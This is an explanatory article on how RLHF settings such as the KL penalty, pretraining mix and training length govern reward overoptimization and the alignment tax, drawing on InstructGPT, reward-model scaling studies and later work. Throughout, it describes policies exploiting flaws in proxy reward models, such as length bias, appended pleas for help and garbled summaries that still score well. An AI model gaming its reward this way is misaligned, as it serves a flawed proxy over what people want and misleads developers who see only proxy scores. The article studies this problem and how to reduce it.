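# How RLHF hyperparameters affect reward overoptimization and the alignment tax

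## What is being traded, and which settings control the trade?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits tasks where people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can explain what makes it good. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one of several training stages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists it alongside fine-tuning on written examples and a newer form of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check.

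People cannot rate every answer a model produces during training, so a second model, trained on a sample of their judgements, scores the answers instead. Its scores only approximate what people think. If training against them goes on long enough, the language model drifts towards answers that score well but that people like less. The same training can also weaken abilities it was not meant to change, such as translation. Developers control these effects with four main settings: a penalty on moving away from the starting model, a weight on ordinary text prediction, the learning rate and the length of training.

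### The pipeline

InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3, is a convenient base case, though an old one by the field's standards. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments on all four settings.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A team of about 40 contractors, the labellers, wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to reproduce them, using about 13,000 prompts. For the copy that would go on to reinforcement learning, the team made two passes over these demonstrations and mixed in 10% of ordinary pretraining text. This copy is the starting point for everything that follows. A frozen version of it also serves as the reference policy, the fixed point from which researchers measure later movement. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that gives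 each possible response a probability. A language model is such a rule.)

In the second step, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI fitted a reward model to the rankings. The reward model is itself a language model, with 6 billion parameters, whose output layer produces a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y. For every pair in which a labeller preferred response y₁ to response y₂, training minimises

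−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A difference of one point between two scores therefore has a definite meaning: the model predicts that a labeller would choose the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. Two points correspond to about 88%. These predictions are far from perfect. In a cross-validation test, reward models predicted the choices of labellers who had supplied their training data 72% of the time, and those of other labellers 70% of the time. Two labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so much of the error comes from disagreement among people.

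The third step is reinforcement learning with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). In each episode, the policy produces one response to one prompt, and the reward model gives it a score, called the proxy reward. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected score. PPO raises the probability of tokens (words or pieces of words) in responses that score above the estimate and lowers it for tokens in responses that score below it. PPO also discourages large updates through a setting called the clip ratio. Once a token's probability has changed by more than this fraction since the policy sampled the batch, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves PPO's objective.

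### The objective, term by term

Ouyang and colleagues trained the policy π to maximise this quantity, where π_ref is the reference policy and z is a passage of pretraining text:

average of [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] + γ · average of [ log π(z) ]

The first term is the proxy reward. The second is a penalty on the log-ratio, which compares the response's probability under the current policy with its probability under the reference policy. The log-ratio is 0 when the two probabilities are equal, so there is no penalty, and 1 when the response has become about 2.7 times as likely, so the penalty is β. The average log-ratio over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

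A small case shows how it works. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. After some training the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The KL divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

A policy that always answered A would have a divergence of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, the maximum in this example. The divergence also depends on direction, and swapping the two policies in the formula gives 0.511. Because RLHF averages over the current policy's responses, the penalty is large for responses that used to be rare and have become common, and much smaller for responses that the policy has stopped giving.

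Now suppose A has a proxy reward of 1 and B has 0. Raising A's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the average reward by 0.4. With β = 0.02, the penalty for that change is 0.007, and the policy that maximises the objective answers A almost always. With β = 2, the penalty is 0.74, which is more than the gain, and the best policy gives A a probability of only about 0.62.

Real responses contain many tokens and the log-ratios add up along them, so divergences in practice are much larger than in this toy case. Best-of-n sampling, which involves no training, gives a sense of scale. It samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate its KL divergence as ln n − (n−1)/n, which is about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. They found that reinforcement learning uses far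 more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimization.

The third term, weighted by γ, is the ordinary pretraining objective, the log-probability the model assigns to text from the original GPT-3 training data. Ouyang and colleagues call the algorithm PPO-ptx when γ is above zero and plain PPO when γ is zero. The reward and the KL penalty are averaged only over responses to the training prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers, while the third term is averaged only over pretraining text.

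### The four settings

| Setting | InstructGPT value | Mechanical effect of turning it up |
|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient, β | 0.02 | Each nat of divergence costs more reward, so the policy settles closer to the reference policy |
| Pretraining coefficient, γ | 27.8 (plain PPO: 0) | Each update pulls harder towards predicting pretraining text well |
| Learning rate | Tuned for each model size | Each update changes the weights more, so the policy moves further per episode; too high a rate makes training diverge |
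| Number of episodes | 256,000 | The policy receives more updates and has longer to move away from the reference policy |

Setting β = 0.02 imposes a weak penalty. Each nat of divergence subtracts 0.02 from the reward, and a reward difference of 0.02 shifts the predicted preference between two responses only from 50% to 50.5%. The value of γ is not comparable to β, even though it is much larger, because β multiplies a log-ratio between two policies and γ multiplies gradients from a text-prediction loss. The amount of pretraining text matters as well as its weight, and OpenAI used eight pretraining examples for every episode.

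The 256,000 episodes make 500 batches of 512. OpenAI split each batch into eight parts and made one pass over them, for about 4,000 updates in total. There were about 31,000 distinct prompts, so the average prompt came up roughly eight times, with a new response each time. Ouyang and colleagues tried several learning rates for each model size and kept the checkpoints (saved copies of the model) that labellers rated highest, so there is no single default learning rate.

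The clip ratio was 0.2, which means that PPO stops rewarding a change once a token's probability rises above 1.2 times its value at sampling or falls below 0.8 times that value. Clipping and the KL penalty both restrain the policy, but in different ways. As Gao and colleagues explain, PPO's built-in restraint compares the policy with a recent version of itself, so it limits how fast the policy changes. The KL penalty, weighted by β, limits the total change because its reference policy is fixed. Slower steps also mean less total change after a given number of updates, so a run with β = 0 is still partly restrained.

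### Two costs

The first downside is overoptimization, the stage of training in which the proxy reward still rises while true quality falls. To detect it, researchers need a measure of true quality, called the gold reward. This can be human ratings or, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger reward model that stands in for human raters. Gold reward typically rises at first and later falls. Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy can score just as well on new prompts, because the problem is that the proxy reward no longer matches what people want. Overoptimization commonly involves length. If longer answers were usually better in the comparison data, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues report seeing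 optimized policies give very long answers when a short one would have been better.

A gold reward is still a stand-in for what labellers intend, because they sometimes choose a response that only appears to do what they asked. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up cannot detect this further gap between labels and intentions.

The second cost is the alignment tax. The phrase is older than InstructGPT and used to cover more than lost performance. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 Arbital page, *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, contains the underlying idea that a careful project to build an advanced AI would need at least 50% more time, or two more years, than one that cut every corner. Christiano (2020), in the talk *Current work in AI alignment*, discussed ways of reducing the "alignment tax", meaning the cost of insisting on aligned systems. The Alignment Forum's entry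 on the term, by markovial and Dakara, keeps the broader meaning, which includes developer time and extra computing power as well as lost performance.

The narrower, measurable sense appears in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). The team at Anthropic compared models' scores on ordinary test questions with and without a long prompt of fourteen example conversations. On Python coding tasks, the prompt lowered the smaller models' scores but raised those of the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, it caused a small loss at every size. The tax can thus be negative, and the paper reports these results under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". Ouyang and colleagues then applied the term to RLHF's effect on GPT-3's public benchmark scores. They wanted the tax low because a high one gives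 people a reason to use unaligned models. Jan Leike, one of the leaders of that team, later called this loss the "performance tax" in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, to distinguish it from the expense of alignment work and the delay it causes. The performance tax is the one that β, γ, the learning rate and the number of episodes affect directly, and it is what "alignment tax" means from here on.

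Overoptimization and the alignment tax can occur separately. Overoptimization is a disagreement between the reward model and human judgement about the task being trained. The alignment tax is a loss of performance on other tasks, and it can appear while the trained task is going well. In InstructGPT, labellers preferred plain PPO's answers to the SFT model's and liked them about as much as PPO-ptx's, but plain PPO scored below GPT-3 on reading comprehension and translation. A perfect reward model would eliminate overoptimization on the training prompts, but it would not by itself protect translation, because rewarding good answers to customers' prompts does little to preserve the ability to translate French sentences that never appear in those prompts.

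### Along the frontier, or a better frontier

Gao and colleagues suggest viewing KL divergence as a resource that training uses up. The frontier is the curve showing the highest gold reward a run can reach at each level of divergence. A setting can change how far along this curve a run travels, or it can shift the curve so that the same divergence yields more or less gold reward.

Suppose a run without a penalty reaches a gold reward of 1.0 at 10 nats, then continues to 40 nats, where its gold reward is lower. A second run, with a penalty, settles at 10 nats. If its gold reward there is also 1.0, the penalty has achieved no more than saving a checkpoint from the first run would have. If its gold reward is 1.2, the penalty has produced a policy that the first run never reached, so no checkpoint from that run can substitute for it.

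Sources disagree about whether the KL penalty shifts the frontier. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, which would mean that it does. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty and saw no measurable shift in gold reward, only an effect like that of stopping early. Their result deserves more weight because they measured the effect, while Lambert only mentions it in passing, but they warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to other hyperparameters.

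Some changes to training shift the curve relating KL divergence to win rate, but do not necessarily reduce overoptimization. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model. Adding a correction for answer length changed the curve, but overoptimization remained and may have got worse.

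Measuring the alignment tax requires the same comparison, with a benchmark score in place of gold reward, to show whether one setting preserves more of the old ability than another at equal KL divergence. KL divergence is useful for this comparison only within a single training method. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL divergence without changing either proxy or gold reward. A small, targeted change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding very little KL divergence.

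## How does true quality change as training moves a model away from its starting point?

As a policy moves away from the reference policy, true quality typically rises fast, levels off and then falls. An early experiment on summaries showed this using human raters. Later work replaced the raters with a large reward model, which made it cheap enough to measure the curve and find its peak.

### Human judgements

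Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained GPT-3-style models to summarise Reddit posts. They measured quality by how often labellers preferred the model's summary to a reference summary written by the post's author. Training on human feedback generally improved quality. The 1.3-billion-parameter policy won 61% of these comparisons, while a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate the reference summaries won 43%.

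The team also tested how hard they could optimize against a reward model before its scores became useless. They took an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, fitted to about 47,000 human comparisons, and trained a series of policies against it with PPO, varying β. Policies with β at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 ended 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats from the SFT model, so halving β multiplied the divergence by five. One far more heavily optimized policy ended about 250 nats away. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the references.

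Because the reference summaries score zero on average, a policy's scores predict how often labellers will prefer its summaries to the references. Labellers liked the summaries better after light optimization. With more optimization, the actual preference rate fell further and further below the predicted rate, and eventually the scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

The summaries from the 250-nat policy still convey the rough gist of each post, but in very odd language. The summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Most of the published samples have a burst of question marks in the middle and a plea for help at the end. A bias in the reward model may explain the plea. Stiennon and colleagues tested their final reward models on posts from a forum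 for embarrassing stories, where posters are not asking for advice. Adding "What should I do?" to a good summary raised its score about two-thirds of the time with the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, and about a quarter of the time with the 6.7-billion-parameter one. A small bias like this does little harm while the policy seldom writes such endings, but training makes them steadily more common.

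ROUGE, an older automatic score based on word overlap with a reference summary, also fails in this way. When the same team optimized it using best-of-n sampling, with n up to 2,048, human preference peaked sooner than it did with the learned reward models, and at a much lower level.

### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring the exact shape of the curve takes far more human judgements than a team can afford, so Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the source of truth. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The team held back 10% for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.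 Nearly all the PPO runs had β = 0. The team shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one, so a gold reward of 1 is an improvement of one standard deviation.

One of their best-of-n examples uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a proxy with just 12 million parameters. Out of 10 samples, the answer with the highest proxy score is "A sponge", which scores 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Out of 100, it is an answer about a tornado, which scores 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Out of 30,000, it is an answer about a pothole, which scores 0.95 on the proxy and 0.55 on the gold model. The gold model also makes mistakes, since it rates the pothole answer above the sponge. The gold score falls and then rises across these three answers, so results for a single prompt do not follow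 a clean curve.

Averages over many prompts do. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward R with these two formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

Here a and b are positive constants fitted separately for each method, and neither is related to the KL coefficient β. Roughly, a sets how fast quality improves and b sets how fast that improvement diminishes.

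Gao and colleagues connect the constants a and b with two ways a proxy can fail. The milder one is noise. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent random error, and both follow normal distributions. Choosing responses with high proxy rewards then partly selects for errors that happen to be high. If the error varies as much as the gold reward does, each extra point of proxy reward adds only half a point of gold reward on average. The average gain is always positive, so this kind of noise cannot make gold reward fall. Gold reward most likely falls because the policy moves on to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on, where patterns such as "longer is better" stop holding. In this interpretation, noise makes a smaller than the proxy's own slope, and unfamiliar responses account for b. The interpretation is reasonable, but the experiments did not separate the two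 causes.

The best-of-n formula has stronger support than the one for reinforcement learning. The team chose it after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions for n up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right near the start, because its slope there is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) would make the slope finite, but the team found that this version extrapolated much worse. It is safest to use the original formula only for moderate and large divergences.

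Reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n, so their curves look quite different when plotted against d. The curves look much more alike when plotted against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues had seen something similar with human raters, who judged PPO and best-of-n summaries about equally good when their average proxy rewards were equal.

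### Where the peak lies

The best stopping point for reinforcement learning follows from the formula. The slope of d(a − b·log d) is

a − b·log d − b

which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. The peak is therefore at

d* = exp(a/b − 1)

Substituting this into the formula reduces the bracket to a − b(a/b − 1) = b, so the highest gold reward is b·d*.

Small changes in a/b have a large effect because the ratio is inside an exponential. The next table holds a at 0.6 and varies b, using illustrative values rather than fitted ones. Varying b alone is realistic because Gao and colleagues found that one value of a worked for reward models of every size, while b fell smoothly as the reward model grew.

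| b | KL divergence at the peak (nats) | Gold reward at the peak | KL divergence at which the whole gain is gone (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 55 | 1.48 | 403 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 1.01 | 122 |
| 0.30 | 7 | 0.82 | 55 |

Cutting b by a fifth, from 0.25 to 0.20, more than triples the divergence at which training should stop and raises the best gold reward by nearly half. A developer who always trained to 55 nats would stop at the peak with the best of these three reward models. With the middle one, the gold reward would be 0.74, about a quarter below its peak, and with the worst one, the policy would be no better than at the start. The right amount of training therefore depends heavily on the quality of the reward model, so a KL target that worked in one project is a poor guide for another.

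The curve is fairly flat near its peak, so stopping slightly early or late loses little of the gain. According to the formula, stopping at half the ideal KL divergence loses about 5% of the peak gain, and stopping at double loses about 8%. Larger errors lose more, especially past the peak, with a 15% loss at a quarter of the ideal divergence and a 39% loss at four times the ideal. If a developer is unsure where the peak is, stopping too early is therefore safer than stopping too late.

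For best-of-n, the same calculation gives a peak at d* = a/(2b), with height a²/(4b). This peak is less sensitive to b because its formulas contain no exponential.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models helped throughout the range Gao and colleagues tested, and b fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. More comparison data also raised gold rewards and reduced overoptimization, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the data did not help. On a test where guessing gives a loss of 0.693, the reward models averaged 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655.

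Policy size had surprisingly little effect on overoptimization. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. The larger policy did not exploit the proxy's weaknesses sooner, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

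A developer can also collect new comparisons partway through and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each:

R(d) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

This curve peaks at k times the original d*, and the peak is k times as high, so two rounds would double the best gold reward. That is probably too optimistic. The team did not test the calculation, which assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. They also expect it to fail once the rounds become too short.

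In all these experiments, the gold model and the proxies share the GPT-3 architecture and may make some of the same mistakes. A policy that exploits a shared mistake gains gold reward as well as proxy reward, so the experiments could understate how soon people would see quality fall. The human results on summaries support the general shape of the curve, but they give little evidence about the values of a and b with real raters.

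### How much divergence a dataset supports

Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how a and b depend on the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September, propose one. If K is the KL divergence a policy may use and M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

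√(min(K, log M))

The proof uses a simplified model in which each possible response has a gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. The starting policy is independent of the rewards, so its average gain is zero. Two separate limits apply to any policy trained on the comparisons.

The KL budget K is one limit on how much reward the policy can gain, because the policy has to shift probability towards good responses and K caps how far it can shift. The gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, by a standard inequality from information theory. Minimizing over t gives a limit of σ√(2K), which is one reason to expect the square root of KL divergence in the earlier formulas.

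The other limit comes from the comparison data, and whichever of the two is lower applies. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data give no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. At best, the policy can pick the best of the roughly 2pM responses that appear in the data and suit the prompt. The expected maximum of that many normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)).

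Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get close to these limits. They choose about √(2M) responses and use the comparisons to cover every pair, which ranks the whole set. For each prompt, the policy draws a random group of up to e^K relevant responses from this set and picks the best. For large K and M, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit. Random errors in the labels change the constants but not the form of the rule.

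In practice, the KL budget K should grow with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, while a larger one brings no further gain and risks overoptimization. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M only from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much data justifies about twice the KL divergence and, leaving constants aside, about 1.4 times the gain. The theory predicts where gains stop but does not explain the decline that follows. Its limit on the gain flattens once K passes log M because the proof assumes a proxy that makes the best possible use of the data. Real proxies use the data less well, and their gold reward can fall past that point.

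In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, the gold model, stood in for the human raters. It labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and the team trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then found the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with each proxy on 128 new prompts, for n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Results were similar for the larger proxies and for noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's ranking.

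These fits leave little doubt that returns diminish sharply as comparisons are added, but they are weaker evidence for the square root. A line in plain log M explained 99.0% for the smallest proxy, and with noisy labels it fit very slightly better than the square-root form. The two curves have nearly the same shape over this range of M, though the square root fit the larger proxies better when the labels were clean. The smooth fit from 600 comparisons upwards also leaves little room for the threshold of 2,000 that Gao and colleagues reported. This may be because the newer proxies started from much stronger base models.

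Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy, which is a more important limit for anyone using PPO. They tested best-of-n and a method that reweights 8,192 existing responses in favour of those with high proxy rewards, which imitates the ideal result of training with a KL penalty. They leave policy training and human preferences to future work. PPO uses KL divergence much less efficiently than best-of-n, so log M should not be read as a literal ceiling in nats. Stiennon and colleagues' final 1.3-billion-parameter policy, which won 61% of its comparisons, had moved 18 nats with about 65,000 training comparisons, and the logarithm of 65,000 is only 11. The advice is more useful as a rule about growth: a team that doubles its comparison data should extend training slightly.

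### Methods without a separate reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and related methods, which train the policy directly on the comparisons, produce a similar curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports tests of three such methods on the Reddit summarization task, using seven values of β and models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones, and how often it chose the models' summaries rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. At values of β that let the policy move far from its starting point, the best results came after only a quarter of the training data.

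The reinforcement-learning formula fits these results well, with GPT-4's win rate in place of gold reward. A quadratic in d, as in the best-of-n formula, fits about equally well, so these results give no reason to prefer the logarithm. Policy size mattered more than it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest overoptimized less, and hardly at all with one of the three methods. This is probably because the policy in these methods also serves as the reward model, with its log-ratio to the reference policy acting as an implicit reward, and a larger model is better in both roles.

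Overoptimization can occur in DPO because the comparisons cover a tiny share of possible responses and the training loss does not determine the probabilities of the rest. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and two labels, one preferring the first response to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. A policy that splits its probability evenly between those two responses minimises the DPO loss, but so does a policy that always gives the third, which was never compared with anything. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) tests a possible remedy called PEPO on a similar three-response problem, where the method finds the best response even though the reference policy strongly favours a worse one.

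## Does a KL penalty achieve anything that stopping earlier would not?

In the most direct test of this question, a KL penalty produced no more gold reward than early stopping could have. Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy several times against a proxy reward model of the same size, varying the strength of the penalty. Runs that had reached the same KL divergence from the starting policy had about the same gold reward, whatever their penalties.

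Without a penalty, KL divergence kept growing, roughly with the square of the number of training steps. A strong penalty made it level off, and gold reward settled at the shared curve's value for that divergence.

The evidence for this overlap is fairly thin. When a reader of Leo Gao's online post announcing the paper asked whether the team had quantified the match, they replied that they had only observed the gold curves overlapping, which meant that early stopping alone could reach any point on the frontier. They were less confident in this result than in the paper's others because it was sensitive to hyperparameters. They had some evidence that other hyperparameters did not produce the same behaviour, but they had seen it again in other environments. The equivalence may therefore carry over better between tasks than between PPO configurations. They did not say which settings break it,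 so a developer cannot tell in advance whether it will hold for a particular run.

### Same gold reward, different policies

At the same KL divergence, a penalised run had a higher proxy reward than an unpenalised one, but no higher gold reward. For example, two runs might each reach 20 nats with a gold reward of 0.8, but have a proxy reward of 1.5 without a penalty and 1.8 with one. The two policies must differ, because the proxy scores them differently. A developer who could see only the proxy reward would conclude that the penalty had produced a better policy. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in their other experiments because it widened this gap between proxy and gold reward.

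A penalty might raise the proxy reward at a given KL divergence by discouraging changes to the policy that increase the divergence without improving the proxy score. With β = 0, these changes don't affect the objective, but with a penalty they lower it, so training tends to reverse them. The lack of any accompanying gain in gold reward is harder to explain.

The reader who raised this in the online discussion argued that the equivalence should fail if the reward model is good enough. If the proxy matched the gold model exactly, a policy with more proxy reward would also have more gold reward, so the penalty would beat early stopping. The person who replied guessed that, because penalised runs take many more steps to reach a given divergence, "those extra steps do something weird", such as exploiting the proxy's mistakes. In that case, a better reward model would leave fewer mistakes to exploit,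 so the proxy advantage would disappear and the equivalence would still hold.

These explanations imply opposite predictions about better reward models, and the experiment does not show which is right. PPO's built-in restraint on each update also slows the growth of KL divergence, and so also adds steps, but Gao and colleagues found that it seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty. They did not know why, but the difference is some evidence that the extra steps are not the whole explanation. Comparing a penalised policy directly with an early-stopped one might help, but when another reader asked how far apart the two were, the team had no data to hand.

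### Human ratings at different values of β

OpenAI's experiments with InstructGPT seem to show that a KL penalty does something early stopping cannot, because removing the penalty made the model worse. People rated models trained with PPO-ptx at a range of values of the KL coefficient β. Ratings were poor at both β = 0 and β = 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02.

The two results are compatible if all the runs had the same length, because β then determines how far each policy has moved when training ends. Suppose the run with β = 0 ends at 100 nats, the run with β = 0.02 at 16 nats and the run with β = 2 at 1 nat. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.25, the formula from the previous section gives gold rewards of 0.24, 1.01 and 0.60. The middle value of β looks much better than the others, although all three runs lie on the same curve. A checkpoint saved from the first run as it passed 16 nats would also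 have scored 1.01.

The result at β = 2 is poor because the penalty subtracts two points of reward for each nat of divergence. Few changes to the policy raise the reward enough to offset this, so the policy hardly moves.

The poor result at β = 0 is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the penalty improved the policy or only that the unpenalised run went on too long. To find out which, the team would have had to collect ratings for earlier checkpoints from that run and compare the best one with the model trained at β = 0.02. The sweep has the advantage of using human ratings, and it is good evidence that β needs tuning when the length of training is fixed, but it does not show that a penalty improves the frontier.

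### Penalties combined with several reward models

A small KL penalty may be more useful when the reward is harder to exploit. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) repeated Gao and colleagues' set-up with openly available models: a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In their main experiments, they also flipped 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

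They trained five proxy reward models instead of one, on the same data but with different random seeds, and tried three ways of combining the scores. The simplest takes the mean. Worst-case optimization takes the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimization takes the mean and subtracts a multiple of the variance, so responses on which the reward models disagree score lower. If four models give a response 1 point and the fifth gives it 3, the mean is 1.4 and the lowest score is 1. The variance is 0.64, so subtracting half of it from the mean leaves 1.08. Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted optimization both remove most of the benefit of fooling a single reward model.

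Without a KL penalty, the two cautious ensemble methods reduced overoptimization in PPO but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty of β = 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of gold reward. A policy trained against a single reward model needed β = 0.2 for the same effect, and its performance suffered significantly. When Coste and colleagues extended the β = 0.01 runs from 3,000 PPO steps to 10,000, the gold reward of policies trained against ensembles stayed close to its best level throughout. They concluded that ensembles remove the need for early stopping.

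The penalty was clearly useful here, but this is not quite evidence against its equivalence to early stopping. The team mostly compared gold rewards at the end of training, which favours any method that keeps the policy from moving past its peak. The finding that β = 0.01 did no notable harm also doesn't show that it raised the peak. Showing that would require comparing the penalised ensemble with the best checkpoint from an unpenalised one. The safest reading is that the ensemble made the reward harder to exploit, and the penalty then kept the policy where the gold reward was high.

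If β only selected a stopping point, some value should stop the policy at its peak with no loss of performance, yet the loss with a single reward model was large. One likely reason is that the reported results average over five separate reward models. These differed only in their random seeds, but in the team's best-of-n tests some led to overoptimization and others did not. Validation loss did not predict which ones would, and the model with the highest loss caused no overoptimization. A penalty strong enough for the most exploitable reward model would hold the policy back too much with the others. For single reward models, the best final gold reward came from a β of 0.01, which did not prevent overoptimization, so the penalty that produces the best final policy can be very different from the one that prevents any decline.

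### How much noise there is between runs

Random variation makes a small improvement in the frontier hard to detect. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on Reddit summarization and on dialogue, using many KL coefficients. They compared PPO with their own algorithm, KLQ, which learns to predict the eventual reward of each possible next token and derives the policy from those predictions. Each run lasted 75,000 episodes, and they plotted its final reward model score on new prompts against its final KL divergence.

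The score went up and down as divergence increased, even after smoothing, whereas it should have risen steadily if β only chose a point on a smooth curve. Brown and colleagues attributed this largely to noise in training. Overoptimization cannot explain the dips, because the plotted score is the proxy reward, which keeps rising during overoptimization. The team had too little computing power to run many repeats, and larger experiments might give cleaner curves, but at this scale a modest gain from the penalty could easily be missed. The same caution applies to Gao and colleagues' curves, which appear to overlap when compared by eye.

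PPO and KLQ reached similar proxy rewards at similar divergences, but GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's answers more often at every coefficient tested, on both tasks. This is roughly the reverse of the earlier result, in which policies with equal divergence and gold reward had different proxy rewards. The team suspects that KLQ's more principled handling of the KL penalty explains the difference. If so, the way an algorithm applies the penalty matters as well as the final divergence. The evidence is preliminary, since each win rate comes from only 32 prompts, each judged in both orders, and an AI judge's preferences may not match people's.

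### The same wrong reward in a smaller region

A more basic objection is that a KL penalty does not fix the faulty reward. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that training with the penalty is equivalent to maximising the proxy reward within a limited distance of the reference policy. A stronger penalty shrinks the permitted region, but training still maximises the same faulty proxy inside it. They call this a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage.

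Suppose the reference policy gives three possible responses, A, B and C, equally often. Their proxy rewards are 2, 1 and 0, but their true values are 0.5, 1 and 0, so the proxy overrates A.

| Policy | Share of A, B and C | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.50 |
| Best policy for the proxy with β = 1 | 67%, 24%, 9% | 0.58 |
| Best policy for the proxy with β = 0 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.50 |
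| Best policy for the true values | 0%, 100%, 0% | 1.00 |

The best value of β here is close to 1, and it recovers only about a sixth of the possible improvement because the proxy always ranks A above B. Early stopping has the same weakness, since it follows the same proxy for a shorter time. The objection is therefore a reason to improve the reward, but not to prefer early stopping to a penalty.

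Distance from the reference policy is also a crude guide to where the reward model can be trusted. A response may be rare under the reference policy and still resemble many responses in the reward model's training data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tests BSPO, which discourages responses unlike those in the training data rather than penalising distance from the reference policy. With KL penalties of several strengths, gold reward kept rising only near the starting policy, while BSPO avoided overoptimization at larger divergences.

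Wang and colleagues correct the reward itself. They consider every reward function within a certain distance of the proxy, measure how far the current policy falls short of the best possible policy under each one, and train the policy to minimise the largest shortfall. In practice, this adds a bonus to responses that have high proxy rewards but that the policy seldom gives.

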